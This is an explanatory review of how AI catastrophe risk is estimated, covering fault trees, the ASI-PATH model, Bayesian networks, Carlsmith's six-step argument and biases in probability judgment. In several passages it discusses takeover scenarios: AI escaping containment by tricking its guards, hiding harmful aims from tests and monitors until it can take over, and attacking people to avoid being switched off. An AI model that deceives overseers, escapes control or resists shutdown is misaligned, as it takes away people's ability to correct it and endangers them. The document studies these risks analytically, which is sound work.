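The 70% has to be a conditional probability, based only on fires in which the sprinklers have failed. If sprinklers usually fail because a water main has burst, the brigade's hoses may be dry too, and the brigade's success rate across all fires would be much too optimistic. Analysts often use the two kinds of tree together, for instance by estimating the sprinklers' failure rate with a fault tree and entering the result in the event tree.

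*Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) suggests event trees for two uncertainties about superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people across a broad range of areas. One tree has two branches, for whether superintelligence is possible. The other has a branch for each year from 2015 to 2100 in which an intellectual breakthrough might make it possible to build. The date matters because Barrett and Baum see the risk as a race in which safety measures must arrive before superintelligence does. A forecaster would need probabilities for when each will arrive, and these may not be independent, since better AI could also speed up safety research.

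### Why dependence matters

Suppose a forecaster lists three ways for AI to cause a catastrophe this century. A system might escape its developers' control (4%), terrorists might use AI to make a weapon (3%), or AI might set off a war between great powers (2%). The chance that at least one of these happens depends on how they are related:

| Relationship between the pathways | Calculation | Chance of at least one |
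|---|---|---|
| No two can both happen | 4% + 3% + 2% | 9% |
| Independent | 1 − 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.98 | 8.7% |
| The smaller two happen only if the largest does | 4% | 4% |

The total probability is at least that of the most likely pathway and at most the sum of all the pathways' probabilities. When the probabilities are small, it makes little difference whether the pathways are treated as mutually exclusive or independent. But if each of the three were ten times as likely, the total would be 90% if they were mutually exclusive, 66% if they were independent, and 40% if they overlapped as much as possible.

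Dependence can have a larger effect when several things must all go wrong. Suppose a developer tests its AI models before release and monitors them afterwards, and each safeguard misses 10% of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, 1% of dangerous models get past both safeguards. If every miss has the same cause, such as a model's ability to hide its aims, 10% get past both, because any model that gets past the first safeguard also gets past the second.

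A forecaster who has both 10% figures right can still be wrong by a factor of ten by misjudging how much the safeguards' failures depend on each other. Using 5% for each safeguard instead of 10% would change the independent estimate only fourfold, from 1% to 0.25%. Even if only 2% of dangerous models can defeat both safeguards and the remaining misses are independent, both fail about 2.7% of the time instead of 1%. Adding more safeguards with the same weakness could never bring that rate below 2%.

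A common cause raises the total risk when several safeguards must all fail, but lowers it when any one of several pathways would be enough, because the pathways overlap. A forecaster who knows that AI risks are correlated therefore also needs to know whether a catastrophe requires all of them or just one.

Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that leaving out common causes can make the top event seem far less likely than it is. In one of their examples, workers install several valves backwards and nobody notices because nobody tests them. In others, vibration or contamination damages several parts at once.

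### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree called ASI-PATH for one kind of AI catastrophe. In this scenario, people build a "seed" AI that repeatedly improves itself until it is superintelligent. The AI then gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world, and uses it to cause a major global catastrophe. The model excludes other AI risks, such as terrorists misusing weaker AI.

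Barrett and Baum set no threshold for a major catastrophe, but they assumed that losing control to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself. Their top event therefore leaves out some futures that count as existential catastrophes in other estimates.

The top event has six main conditions, all joined by AND gates. Three of them lead to the decisive advantage: superintelligence through self-improvement must be possible, someone must build a seed AI, and containment must fail. The other three make the AI's actions unsafe: people must fail to give it safe goals, the AI must fail to adopt them on its own, and nothing must deter it.

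Barrett and Baum did not break the question of whether superintelligence is possible into smaller ones. They noted that some researchers doubt that people could ever build a human-level AI, or that such an AI could then build a better one.

The branch for building a seed AI has an OR gate, because developers could succeed in several ways. They might design an AI with general human-level abilities, one that is weak at most tasks but excellent at AI research, or one modelled partly on the brain. They might also copy a whole human brain in software. That option has its own AND gate, because they would have to scan the brain, turn the scan into a digital description and then run it. Boxes marked "other" cover anything the authors had not thought of.

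The containment branch covers limits on self-improvement and restrictions on the finished superintelligence. The limits could fail during a rapid "hard takeoff", which leaves people no time to intervene, or during a slower "soft takeoff". In either case the AI might gain more or faster hardware, or better software. The restrictions could fail because nobody imposed any or because the AI escaped, perhaps by tricking its guards.

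The paper is inconsistent about how these two kinds of failure combine. One sentence joins them with OR, but the next requires the AI both to take off and to escape containment. If each failure had an independent 50% chance, containment would fail 75% of the time with an OR gate and 25% with an AND gate. AND fits the paper's definition of containment better, because stopping the AI at either stage would keep it from dominating the world.

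Human attempts to give the AI safe goals receive the most detail. Before launch, developers might try to prove mathematically that the goals will stay safe. They might instead train the AI towards safe goals as it improves, which would require a soft takeoff, or they might try something else. Each approach could fail for any of five reasons: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Each failure could occur before or during takeoff, which makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 basic failures.

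Barrett and Baum also drew this branch in terms of specific safety measures. Before launch, developers could give the AI safe goals, make its goals stable, keep it open to later training or take some other measure. They did not know whether one of these would be enough or whether all four would be necessary, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing and any one is enough for safety, the chance of overall failure is 6%, because all four must fail. If all four are necessary, the chance rises to 94%, because a single failure leaves the AI unsafe. Barrett and Baum suggest that a forecaster could give each version of the gate a probability. Equal weights would give a 50% chance of overall failure, but that figure would mostly reflect ignorance about the gate.

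The last two conditions have no further branches. Some researchers think a sufficiently intelligent mind would become cooperative. Others think almost any simple goal is dangerous, because an AI built to win at chess might seize the world's resources to play better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nothing could deter an AI that already had a decisive advantage.

### Where people could intervene

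Barrett and Baum added five possible interventions to the tree, with arrows to the events that each might affect:

| Intervention | Where it acts | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Boards that review risky projects | Building a seed AI; creating superintelligence without containment | They may miss secret or foreign projects |
| Encouraging safety research | All 30 ways of failing to make goals safe | Funders may not know which research reduces the risk |
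| Enhancing human abilities | Soft takeoff | Enhanced people might build unsafe AI |
| Confining the AI, for example by cutting it off from the outside world | Escape from containment | The AI may find a way out |
| Using other AIs to stop it | Escape from containment | The other AIs must be willing and able to stop it |

The arrows can differ in strength. For instance, a review board might easily find a large project to model the brain but have less influence over AI that emerges from existing computer networks.

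The 2016 paper treats each event as either true or false and gives no probabilities, because Barrett and Baum thought careful estimates would take much more research. They intended the model to help people discuss the risk, find the main uncertainties, choose early signs to monitor and look for ways to intervene. Their research group, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, noted that adding probabilities would make it possible to estimate how well each intervention works.

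### Adding numbers to the tree

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, added illustrative probabilities to the six main conditions. They wanted to show how disagreements between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel would affect the total:

| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position |
|---|---|---|
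| Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | 100% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) |
| Someone builds a seed AI | 100% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) |
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% |
| People fail to make the AI's goals safe | 90% | 40% |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 95% | 50% |
| Nothing deters the AI | 100% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) |
| Catastrophe (product of the six) | 51% | 10% |

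Baum and colleagues chose these figures themselves, based on the two men's published arguments. Bostrom argues that an AI with harmful aims could hide them until it was strong enough to take over, whereas Goertzel expects it to reveal them early. Bostrom also considers it harder than Goertzel does to teach an AI human values. He expects an AI to preserve its goals, while Goertzel thinks that superintelligent minds may converge on shared values.

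Baum and colleagues then weighted the two positions by how plausible they found each one. They gave Bostrom's position a weight of 10% on containment, 30% on human efforts to make goals safe and 90% on the AI's own goals. The weighted probabilities were 51%, 55% and 90.5%, and their product was about 25%.

These totals depend on the three inputs that Baum and colleagues set to 100% for convenience. They doubted in particular that anyone was certain to build a seed AI. If the chance of someone building one were 10%, the 25% would fall to 2.5%. They also warned that some of the other inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, so the results show how the calculation works but are poor evidence about the size of the risk.

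Their way of averaging also implicitly assumes that whether Bostrom is right about containment is unrelated to whether he is right about goals. With equal weights, averaging the two positions on each condition and then multiplying gives 26%. If one of the two men must be right about everything, the correct calculation is the average of 51% and 10%, or about 31%.

The conditions may also be linked to each other. Strict confinement would make containment less likely to fail, but it might stop the AI from learning human values through contact with people. Suppose confinement cuts the chance of containment failure in Goertzel's column from 50% to 40%, but raises the chance that people fail to make the AI's goals safe from 40% to 60%. The total risk would rise from 10% to 12%. An analyst who changed only the containment figure would predict a fall to 8%.

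Forecasters who want better inputs can use data where data exist and expert judgment elsewhere. In their companion chapter, Barrett and Baum suggest asking superintelligence experts which steps matter and forecasting specialists how long major technologies usually take. Base rates can therefore supply numbers for parts of a tree. Barrett and Baum also warn that entering 50% for every unknown is not neutral, because the result depends on the tree's structure. With 50% for each main condition, their simpler tree, which has four conditions, gives 6.3%, while the fuller one, which has six, gives 1.6%. Judgments about the separate inputs can also be biased, and the way a question describes an event can change the probability people assign to it.

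### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events in which arrows show which events depend directly on which others. Engineers can add common causes to a fault tree one at a time, whereas a Bayesian network represents dependence throughout. Each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of states of the events with arrows pointing to it, known as its parents. The probability of any complete set of outcomes is the product

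P(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>) = P(x<sub>1</sub> | parents of x<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(x<sub>n</sub> | parents of x<sub>n</sub>).

The two safeguards on dangerous AI models can form a small network. Suppose that 20% of the models come from developers in a hurry, and that hurry weakens both testing and monitoring. Each safeguard fails 40% of the time if the developer is in a hurry and 2.5% of the time otherwise. Once it is known whether the developer is in a hurry, the failures are independent. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, since 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.1. But the chance that both fail is

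0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.025² = 0.0325,

or about 3.3%, more than three times the 1% for safeguards that are independent overall.

The network also shows how new evidence should change the estimate. If testing has missed a dangerous model, the chance that the developer was in a hurry rises from 20% to 80% (0.08/0.1). The chance that monitoring will also miss the model rises from 10% to 32.5%. A forecaster who assumed the two failures were independent would have left it at 10%.

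In return, the forecaster has to make more judgments. A yes-or-no event with *k* yes-or-no parents needs 2<sup>*k*</sup> probabilities, so one with five parents needs 32. Six numbers are enough to find the chance that all six main conditions in ASI-PATH hold, if each is the probability of one condition given that the earlier ones hold. Describing every possible dependence among the six would take 63 numbers. A network with few arrows needs far fewer, but each missing arrow is a judgment that one event does not directly depend on another.

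*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to compare this approach with simpler scenario models. Jackson and colleagues value Bayesian networks for making dependence explicit and for letting analysts update risk estimates with capability tests, simulated attacks and real incidents. But large networks take a lot of computation, and experts struggle to give well-calibrated probabilities for them. Jackson and colleagues also point out that traditional engineering methods assume analysts can identify most failures in advance, which is much harder for general-purpose AI than for a reactor.

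### A larger map of the arguments

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project took on much more of the debate than ASI-PATH. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Davidmanheim, 2021) introduced it as an attempt to map the main disagreements about catastrophic AI risk and turn the map into software that can handle probabilities. The team built on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, reviewed the literature and consulted experts (*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, 2022).

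The map covers progress in hardware and AI, competition between developers, the speed of takeoff and several approaches to safety, and links them to different kinds of catastrophe. An arrow between two questions means that information about one should change the estimate for the other, whether or not one causes the other. The inputs include analogies with human evolution, so evidence from comparable cases can affect estimates elsewhere in the map.

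For a later version with numbers, the team started from Carlsmith's narrower argument. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes a model with about 150 components, built around Carlsmith's six premises. Users can enter their own probabilities or those of the experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median figure for existential catastrophe was about 9%, but a few reviewers gave no figure because they were reluctant to accept the six-part breakdown. The team also fitted a curve to the spread of the reviewers' answers, which gives a 10% chance that expert opinion is above 17% and a 5% chance that it is above 27%.

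Participants in a workshop on the model found the later premises hard to judge. Even if safe AI is hard to build, a careful developer might have succeeded while reckless competitors failed, and its AI might help defend against theirs. To estimate the chance of serious damage, a forecaster therefore has to consider worlds where safe AI is already helping with defence, where early accidents have prompted a strong response, and where a dangerous system appears too quickly for anyone to react. The forecaster then has to judge how likely each world is, given the earlier premises, and how likely serious damage would be in each.

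## How wording and detail change judged probabilities

Most of the probabilities in fault trees and scenario models come from human judgment, and people's answers depend on how a question describes the event. Psychologists have studied this by describing the same event in different ways and comparing the probabilities people give. The experiments in this section concerned illness, crime, diplomacy and car repairs, so a forecaster has to infer how such changes in description would affect an estimate of AI risk.

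### The conjunction fallacy

A combination of two events cannot be more probable than either event alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

The chance that AI escapes its developers' control and causes a catastrophe cannot exceed the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge the more detailed scenario more probable.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option. That option cannot be more likely, because every bank teller who is active in the feminist movement is also a bank teller. Tversky and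 Kahneman thought the students were judging how well each option matched the description. When other students learned only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost all of them avoided the error.

Forecasters made similar errors about world events. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some judged the probability of a bare outcome in 1983, and others judged the same outcome together with a possible cause. A group of 245 undergraduates answered similar questions. These are the geometric means:

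| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and US consumption falls 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |

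Adding the invasion of Poland more than tripled the estimate, although it made the event more specific and therefore less probable. Detail could raise estimates of AI risk in the same way. Survey respondents asked how likely terrorists are to use AI to design a virus that kills a tenth of humanity might give a higher answer than respondents asked how likely AI is to contribute to any disaster of that size.

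The two forecasts about diplomatic relations cannot both be right, but the experiment does not show which is wrong. The forecasters may have overrated the invasion scenario, or they may have underrated the outcome alone because they could not think of a reason for it. Tversky and Kahneman allowed for both errors. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust the probability given to a detailed AI story, but it is weak evidence that estimates of the total risk are too high.

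They also warned that scenarios make an outcome that follows from one series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways. A forecaster who judges the total risk from AI by the most convincing story may give that story too much weight and all the other routes to catastrophe too little.

A motive can make an event seem more likely, much as a cause can. In another experiment, 171 students read about Mr P., a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked what a police investigation might conclude. For half of them, one possibility was that he had killed an employee, and 23% of this group ranked that as more likely than Mr P. being a drug addict. For the other half, the possibility was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, and 50% ranked that above drug addiction. The motive rules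 out killings for revenge or in self-defence, so it should have lowered the probability. Many accounts of AI catastrophe also include a motive, such as an AI that attacks people to stop them switching it off. The motive could make such an attack seem more likely than an attack for any reason.

Knowing the subject did little to prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath but rarely causes partial paralysis. On average across five such cases, 91% of the doctors ranked a combination of a common and a rare symptom as more likely than the rare symptom alone. AI researchers may be no less prone to this error when they judge scenarios about AI.

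### Whether better wording removes the effect

Some psychologists blame the wording of the question for the students' answer. In ordinary conversation, offering a choice between "bank teller" and "bank teller and feminist" may imply that the first option means a bank teller who is not a feminist. Dulany and Hilton (1991), in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, argue that choosing the second option is a fallacy only if people take "bank teller" to include feminist bank tellers.

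Tversky and Kahneman had tried several ways of preventing this misreading:

| Version of the Linda question | People | Share who favoured the conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Rate each, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for a $10 prize | 60 | 56% |
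| Rate each (graduate students who had taken several statistics courses) | 64 | 36% |

Clearer wording and training in statistics both helped, so misreading may account for some of the original 85%, but it is unlikely to account for all of it. After the medical questions, 60 of 62 doctors confirmed that they had assumed the patient might have other symptoms besides the one listed.

Experiments in which nobody sees both statements are harder to explain as misreadings. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, includes one with 86 students. Some ranked "bank teller" by probability among other descriptions of Linda, while others ranked "bank teller and feminist" among the same descriptions. The average rank was 4.4 for "bank teller" and 3.3 for "bank teller and feminist", where 1 is the most probable. *Conjunction Fallacy* likewise points out that the forecasters in Istanbul who judged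 the suspension of diplomatic relations had seen no mention of Poland, so they had no reason to read the question as "suspension but no invasion".

Each person in these experiments judged only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. AI forecasts are usually made the same way, with one survey covering a specific scenario and another covering the total risk. The scenario can therefore get a higher estimate than the total risk, even if every respondent reads the question sensibly.

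Changing the numerical format was more effective. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a health survey of adult men. In one version, 147 students estimated the percentage of men who had had a heart attack and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% wrongly gave a higher figure for the second group. The error rate fell to 31% among 159 students who also estimated the percentage of men over 55. It was 25% among 117 students who estimated how many of 100 men fell into each group, and 11% among 360 students who used counts and also estimated the number over 55.

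A forecaster could use this method by imagining 100 possible futures and estimating how many include AI escaping human control, how many include AI causing a catastrophe, and how many include both. This might help less than it did in the health survey, because 100 men are much easier to picture than 100 versions of the century. Answer formats have also affected responses in surveys about human extinction.

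Answers to the health questions also suggest why a plausible cause is so persuasive. In one version, 58% of 115 students thought a Mr F. was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. When the question instead paired Mr F.'s heart attack with an unrelated Mr G. being over 55, only 29% of 90 students made the equivalent error. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people first judge how likely the effect is given its cause, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of both happening. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's argument put the chance of catastrophe at 6% if AGI arrives by 2070, which implies a 2.4% chance of both. A forecaster asked directly for the chance of both could easily give an answer too close to 6%.

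### Support theory and the unpacking effect

Listing scenarios can raise an estimate even when nobody adds a cause or a motive. Unpacking an event means replacing a general description with some or all of the cases it covers. For example, "AI causes a catastrophe" might become "AI causes a catastrophe through loss of control, terrorism, war or some other route". The two descriptions cover the same futures, so they should get the same probability. People usually judge an event more probable when its cases are spelled out, which is called the unpacking effect.

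Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If exactly one of two hypotheses A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)],

where s(A) and s(B) are the support for each. A is called the focal hypothesis, because it is the one the question asks about. Unpacking a hypothesis usually increases its support, either by reminding people of cases they had forgotten or by making familiar cases more prominent. Unpacking the focal hypothesis therefore raises its judged probability, while unpacking the alternative lowers it.

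Invented numbers show how much this could matter for AI. Suppose that a forecaster's support is 1 for a catastrophe and 9 for survival without one, and that spelling out the cases doubles the support for either side:

| Description | Support for catastrophe | Support for survival | Judged chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side unpacked | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Catastrophe unpacked | 2 | 9 | 18% |
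| Survival unpacked | 1 | 18 | 5% |
| Both unpacked | 2 | 18 | 10% |

Most lists of AI scenarios unpack only the catastrophe. An equivalent list for survival might include slow technical progress, effective safety research, strict regulation, early accidents that prompt a response, and AI systems that help to contain other AI systems. A forecaster who reads only the first list is likely to give a higher estimate than one who reads only the second. Unpacking an event means listing alternative ways it could happen, any one of which would be enough. Dividing it instead into stages that must all occur can make the estimate too low, an error known as the multiple-stage fallacy.

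In some of the early evidence, people gave a higher probability to dying from heart disease, cancer or other natural causes than to dying from any natural cause. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) reports that Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky found a similar effect for murder in 1997. People gave "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" a higher probability than "homicide" when the alternative was accidental death. The longer description may have brought to mind kinds of murder, such as crimes of passion, that "homicide" did not. Rottenstreich and Tversky also found the effect when they unpacked "the trial will not result in a guilty verdict" into an acquittal or a hung jury. But they had predicted it in three cases and found it in only two.

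The effect is larger when people judge each case separately and their answers are added up. According to support theory, a general description has at most as much support as the same description with its cases spelled out, which has at most as much as the separate cases added together. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997), 115 students and staff at Stanford read about college students who were each studying one of four social sciences. Each question named one other course a student had taken and asked how likely that student was to be studying a particular one of the four subjects. For each course, people judged all four subjects, each for a different student. Since the course was the only real clue, the four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but only 7 of the 115 people had totals of 100% or less.

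The formula shows how such totals arise. When people judge whether a student is studying economics, they compare economics with "not economics" and do not give the other three subjects their full weight. Suppose all four subjects have equal support, but people count only half the support for the other three. Each subject then gets a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the four add up to 160%.

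The totals were also higher when the course was typical of social science students, such as statistics, than when it was untypical, such as modern physics. A statistics course fits all four subjects, so it raised the judged probability of each, even though all four could not become more likely at once. News of faster AI progress similarly fits several routes to catastrophe, but raising the probability of every route may be justified, because the probability of no catastrophe can fall. This makes it harder to tell how much of the rise is an error.

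### Search planners and the missing hunter

In *Cognition in the woods*, Hill (2012) tested unpacking on search planners, who regularly have to estimate probabilities. When someone goes missing in a forest, planners mark out a search area, divide it into segments and judge how likely the person is to be in each. They also give a probability to "the rest of the world", meaning anywhere outside the search area. Hill argues that if this probability starts too low, searchers may wait too long before looking outside the area.

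Hill recruited 32 men with search-planning experience at a search and rescue conference and showed them a map of a fictional search for a deer hunter, with an area marked on it. They first judged how likely he was to be inside or outside that area. Half then judged the probability that he was in each of five segments of the area, while the other half judged the probability of each of five ways he could have left it. Everyone then judged the two overall probabilities again.

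| Group | Hunter is outside: first estimate | Hunter is outside: second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Considered five ways of leaving | 19% | 22% |
| Considered five segments inside | 16% | 14% |

The difference between the groups' changes was statistically significant but small, and only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate for the possibility they had unpacked. The separate estimates gave a much bigger error. The probabilities for the five ways of leaving added up to 72% on average, almost four times the planners' first estimate of 19%. Those for the five segments added up to 107%, although the planners had given the whole area 82%. Experience did not seem to help. Half of the more experienced planners showed an unpacking effect, compared with 3 of the 16 less experienced ones, but the sample is too small to show that experience makes the effect worse.

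A forecaster who asks for separate probabilities of AI takeover, terrorism, war and other disasters and adds them up could overstate the total in the same way. When the planners judged the total again, they largely avoided this error, estimating 22% rather than 72%. But Hill did not test which figure was more accurate, because the hunter was fictional and had no true location. The planners may have corrected an inflated sum or been reluctant to abandon their first answer.

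Similar errors occur in medicine. Hill cites an experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues in which doctors judged the probabilities of several possible outcomes for a heart patient. The totals averaged 164%.

Hill suggests that half of a planning team could unpack the search area while the other half unpacks the ways of leaving it. For AI, half of a group could list routes to catastrophe and the other half routes to survival before they compare estimates. Hill also warns against considering only ways the main hypothesis could be wrong. Planners who did that might abandon the search area too soon, just as forecasters who studied only routes to survival might dismiss a real danger.

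### Branches missing from a fault tree

Unpacking experiments add cases to a description. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a reprint of a 1978 study, also tested what happens when cases are missing. Its fault tree showed reasons a car might fail to start, with four to eight main branches that included a weak battery, a faulty fuel system and "all other problems".

Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and judged how many belonged under each branch of a tree of possible causes. Some saw the full tree, which had seven branches, and others saw a tree with three of the main branches removed. If the missing branches covered 30 of the 100 cars, those 30 should have moved to "all other problems", because the cars still had the same faults. But the mechanics were quite insensitive to what the tree left out, and put too few of the missing cases under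 "all other problems" and too many under the branches they could see.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which faults belong under which branch (ambiguity), or trust the tree's author to have included everything important (credibility). The first two could affect a forecaster who draws up a list of AI scenarios alone. The third would mainly affect readers of someone else's list, especially if an expert wrote it.

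The mechanics were dividing up failures that had already happened, so the missing branches did not change the total. A forecaster of AI risk usually has to estimate the total too. If the forecaster adds up the probabilities of the listed routes and allows too little for unlisted ones, the total will be too low. Barrett and Baum's tree has boxes marked "other" for routes it doesn't list, but whoever fills in the numbers may still give those boxes too low a probability.

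Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches. Adding detail to the tree or to some of its branches had only small effects. People might therefore rate misuse as a bigger share of the danger if an AI risk list has separate entries for "terrorist misuse" and "government misuse" than if it has a single entry for "misuse". A forecaster could check for this by combining or splitting a few entries and seeing whether the estimates change.

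### When spelling out cases lowers an estimate

Unpacking can also lower an estimate. Hadjichristidis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students gave a lower probability to "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" than to "death from a natural cause". In the experiments on support theory, naming heart disease and cancer raised the estimate. One likely reason is that heart disease and cancer are typical natural causes of death, whereas asthma and flu are not.

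To test this explanation, Hadjichristidis and colleagues gave 162 British and American students short descriptions followed by questions. One concerned Sarah, an energetic eight-year-old who loved her stuffed animals. The students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pet, as opposed to loving all pets. In some versions, the question named a typical example of a pet she might hate (tarantulas) or an untypical one (horses), followed by "or some other types of pets". Across all the descriptions, the average answers were:

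| Wording | Average probability |
|---|---|
| No example | 56.2% |
| Typical example | 57.3% |
| Untypical example | 44.6% |

Other students memorised the examples before answering the question without them. Their estimates averaged about 55% for both kinds of example, so an untypical case lowered the estimate only when it was part of the question. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people already have typical cases in mind when they hear a general description, whereas an untypical example makes them judge something that seems improbable. The results rest on only seven descriptions, but Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, reached the same conclusion after finding that typical examples had no effect and untypical examples lowered the estimates.

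The first examples on a list of AI scenarios could therefore strongly affect people's estimates. A question about catastrophe "through hijacked satellites or any other route" might get a lower estimate than a question with no examples. A forecaster who describes an unusual scenario to make people take the risk seriously could lead them to take it less seriously.

The numbers attached to a list can also lower an estimate. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 376 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. One group read that a single type of flea carried the infection, and a second read the names of seven types. A third group also saw the probability for each type, such as 8%, and these added up to 58%. Everyone then used a slider to show how likely infection seemed. It ran from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely" and showed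 no numbers, but the researchers scored it from 0 to 100:

| Information besides the 58% total | Average score |
|---|---|
| One type of flea | 56.2 |
| Seven types of flea | 61.1 |
| Seven types of flea, with a probability for each | 47.9 |

Listing the possible outcomes without probabilities raised the perceived risk, as support theory predicts, but including a small probability for each outcome lowered it. Karmarkar and Kupor think that each small number prompts people to consider why the outcome might not happen, and that people combine these thoughts in a way closer to averaging than to adding.

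In another experiment, 308 people judged the chance of a headache from a medicine. Some were told that it caused headaches in 70% of patients through one protein. Others were also told that it caused them in another 0.001% through a second protein. The second group rated the chance lower on average, at 6.9 out of 10 compared with 7.5, even though it was slightly higher. An 86% chance of an allergic reaction also seemed lower when the researchers divided it into 46% and 40%, so the effect was not limited to tiny probabilities.

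These results are mainly about how people react to an estimate that someone else has calculated. If a report lists ten routes to an AI catastrophe with a 1% chance each, its readers may be less worried than if it had only given a total of 10%. Stating the total clearly may not prevent this, because everyone in the flea experiment had read the 58% figure. A forecaster who adds up the numbers will get the right sum, but may dismiss it because it feels too high.

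The table shows how each effect could change an AI risk estimate. Tversky and Kahneman tested the remedies for the conjunction fallacy, but the other remedies are suggestions.

| Bias | Trigger | Likely direction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy | A plausible cause or motive added to the outcome | Raises the scenario's estimate, sometimes above that of the bare outcome | Estimate each event as well as the combination; use counts out of 100 |
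| Unpacking the catastrophe | A list of typical routes to disaster | Up, especially if someone adds separate estimates | Judge the total again after the separate routes |
| Unpacking survival | A list of ways to avoid disaster | Down | Unpack both sides in equal detail |
| Untypical examples | Unusual routes named in the question | Down | Ask some people the question without examples |
| Unlikelihood effect | A small probability shown beside each route | Down, in readers' impressions | Base decisions on the calculated total |
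| Omission | Routes missing from the list | Down, if the total is a sum of the listed routes | Estimate "other routes" separately; compare independent lists |
| Splitting a branch | One route shown as two | Up for that route's share of the risk | Group the routes in several ways and compare the results |

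## Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

Listing alternative routes to a catastrophe usually raises people's estimates of its probability, while dividing one route into steps that must all occur can lower them. Most of the debate about the second method concerns Carlsmith's 5% estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI.

### Carlsmith's six probabilities

The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand fairly accurately what they could do by gaining power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, short for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the last column multiplies the figures so far:

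| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
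| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each figure. Step 2 could fail if collections of specialised programs do the work that seems to need a strategic planner. Step 3 was the hardest to judge. Removing every tendency to seek power looks difficult, but developers only need to prevent it in the situations a system will encounter. At step 4, Carlsmith expected smaller failures to give some warning, but also expected careless developers to press ahead and put pressure on the others. Step 5 is far from certain, since $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

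Carlsmith did not put much weight on the exact result. The total ranged from about 1% with low inputs to about 40% with high ones, and Carlsmith's best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations seemed important at the time.

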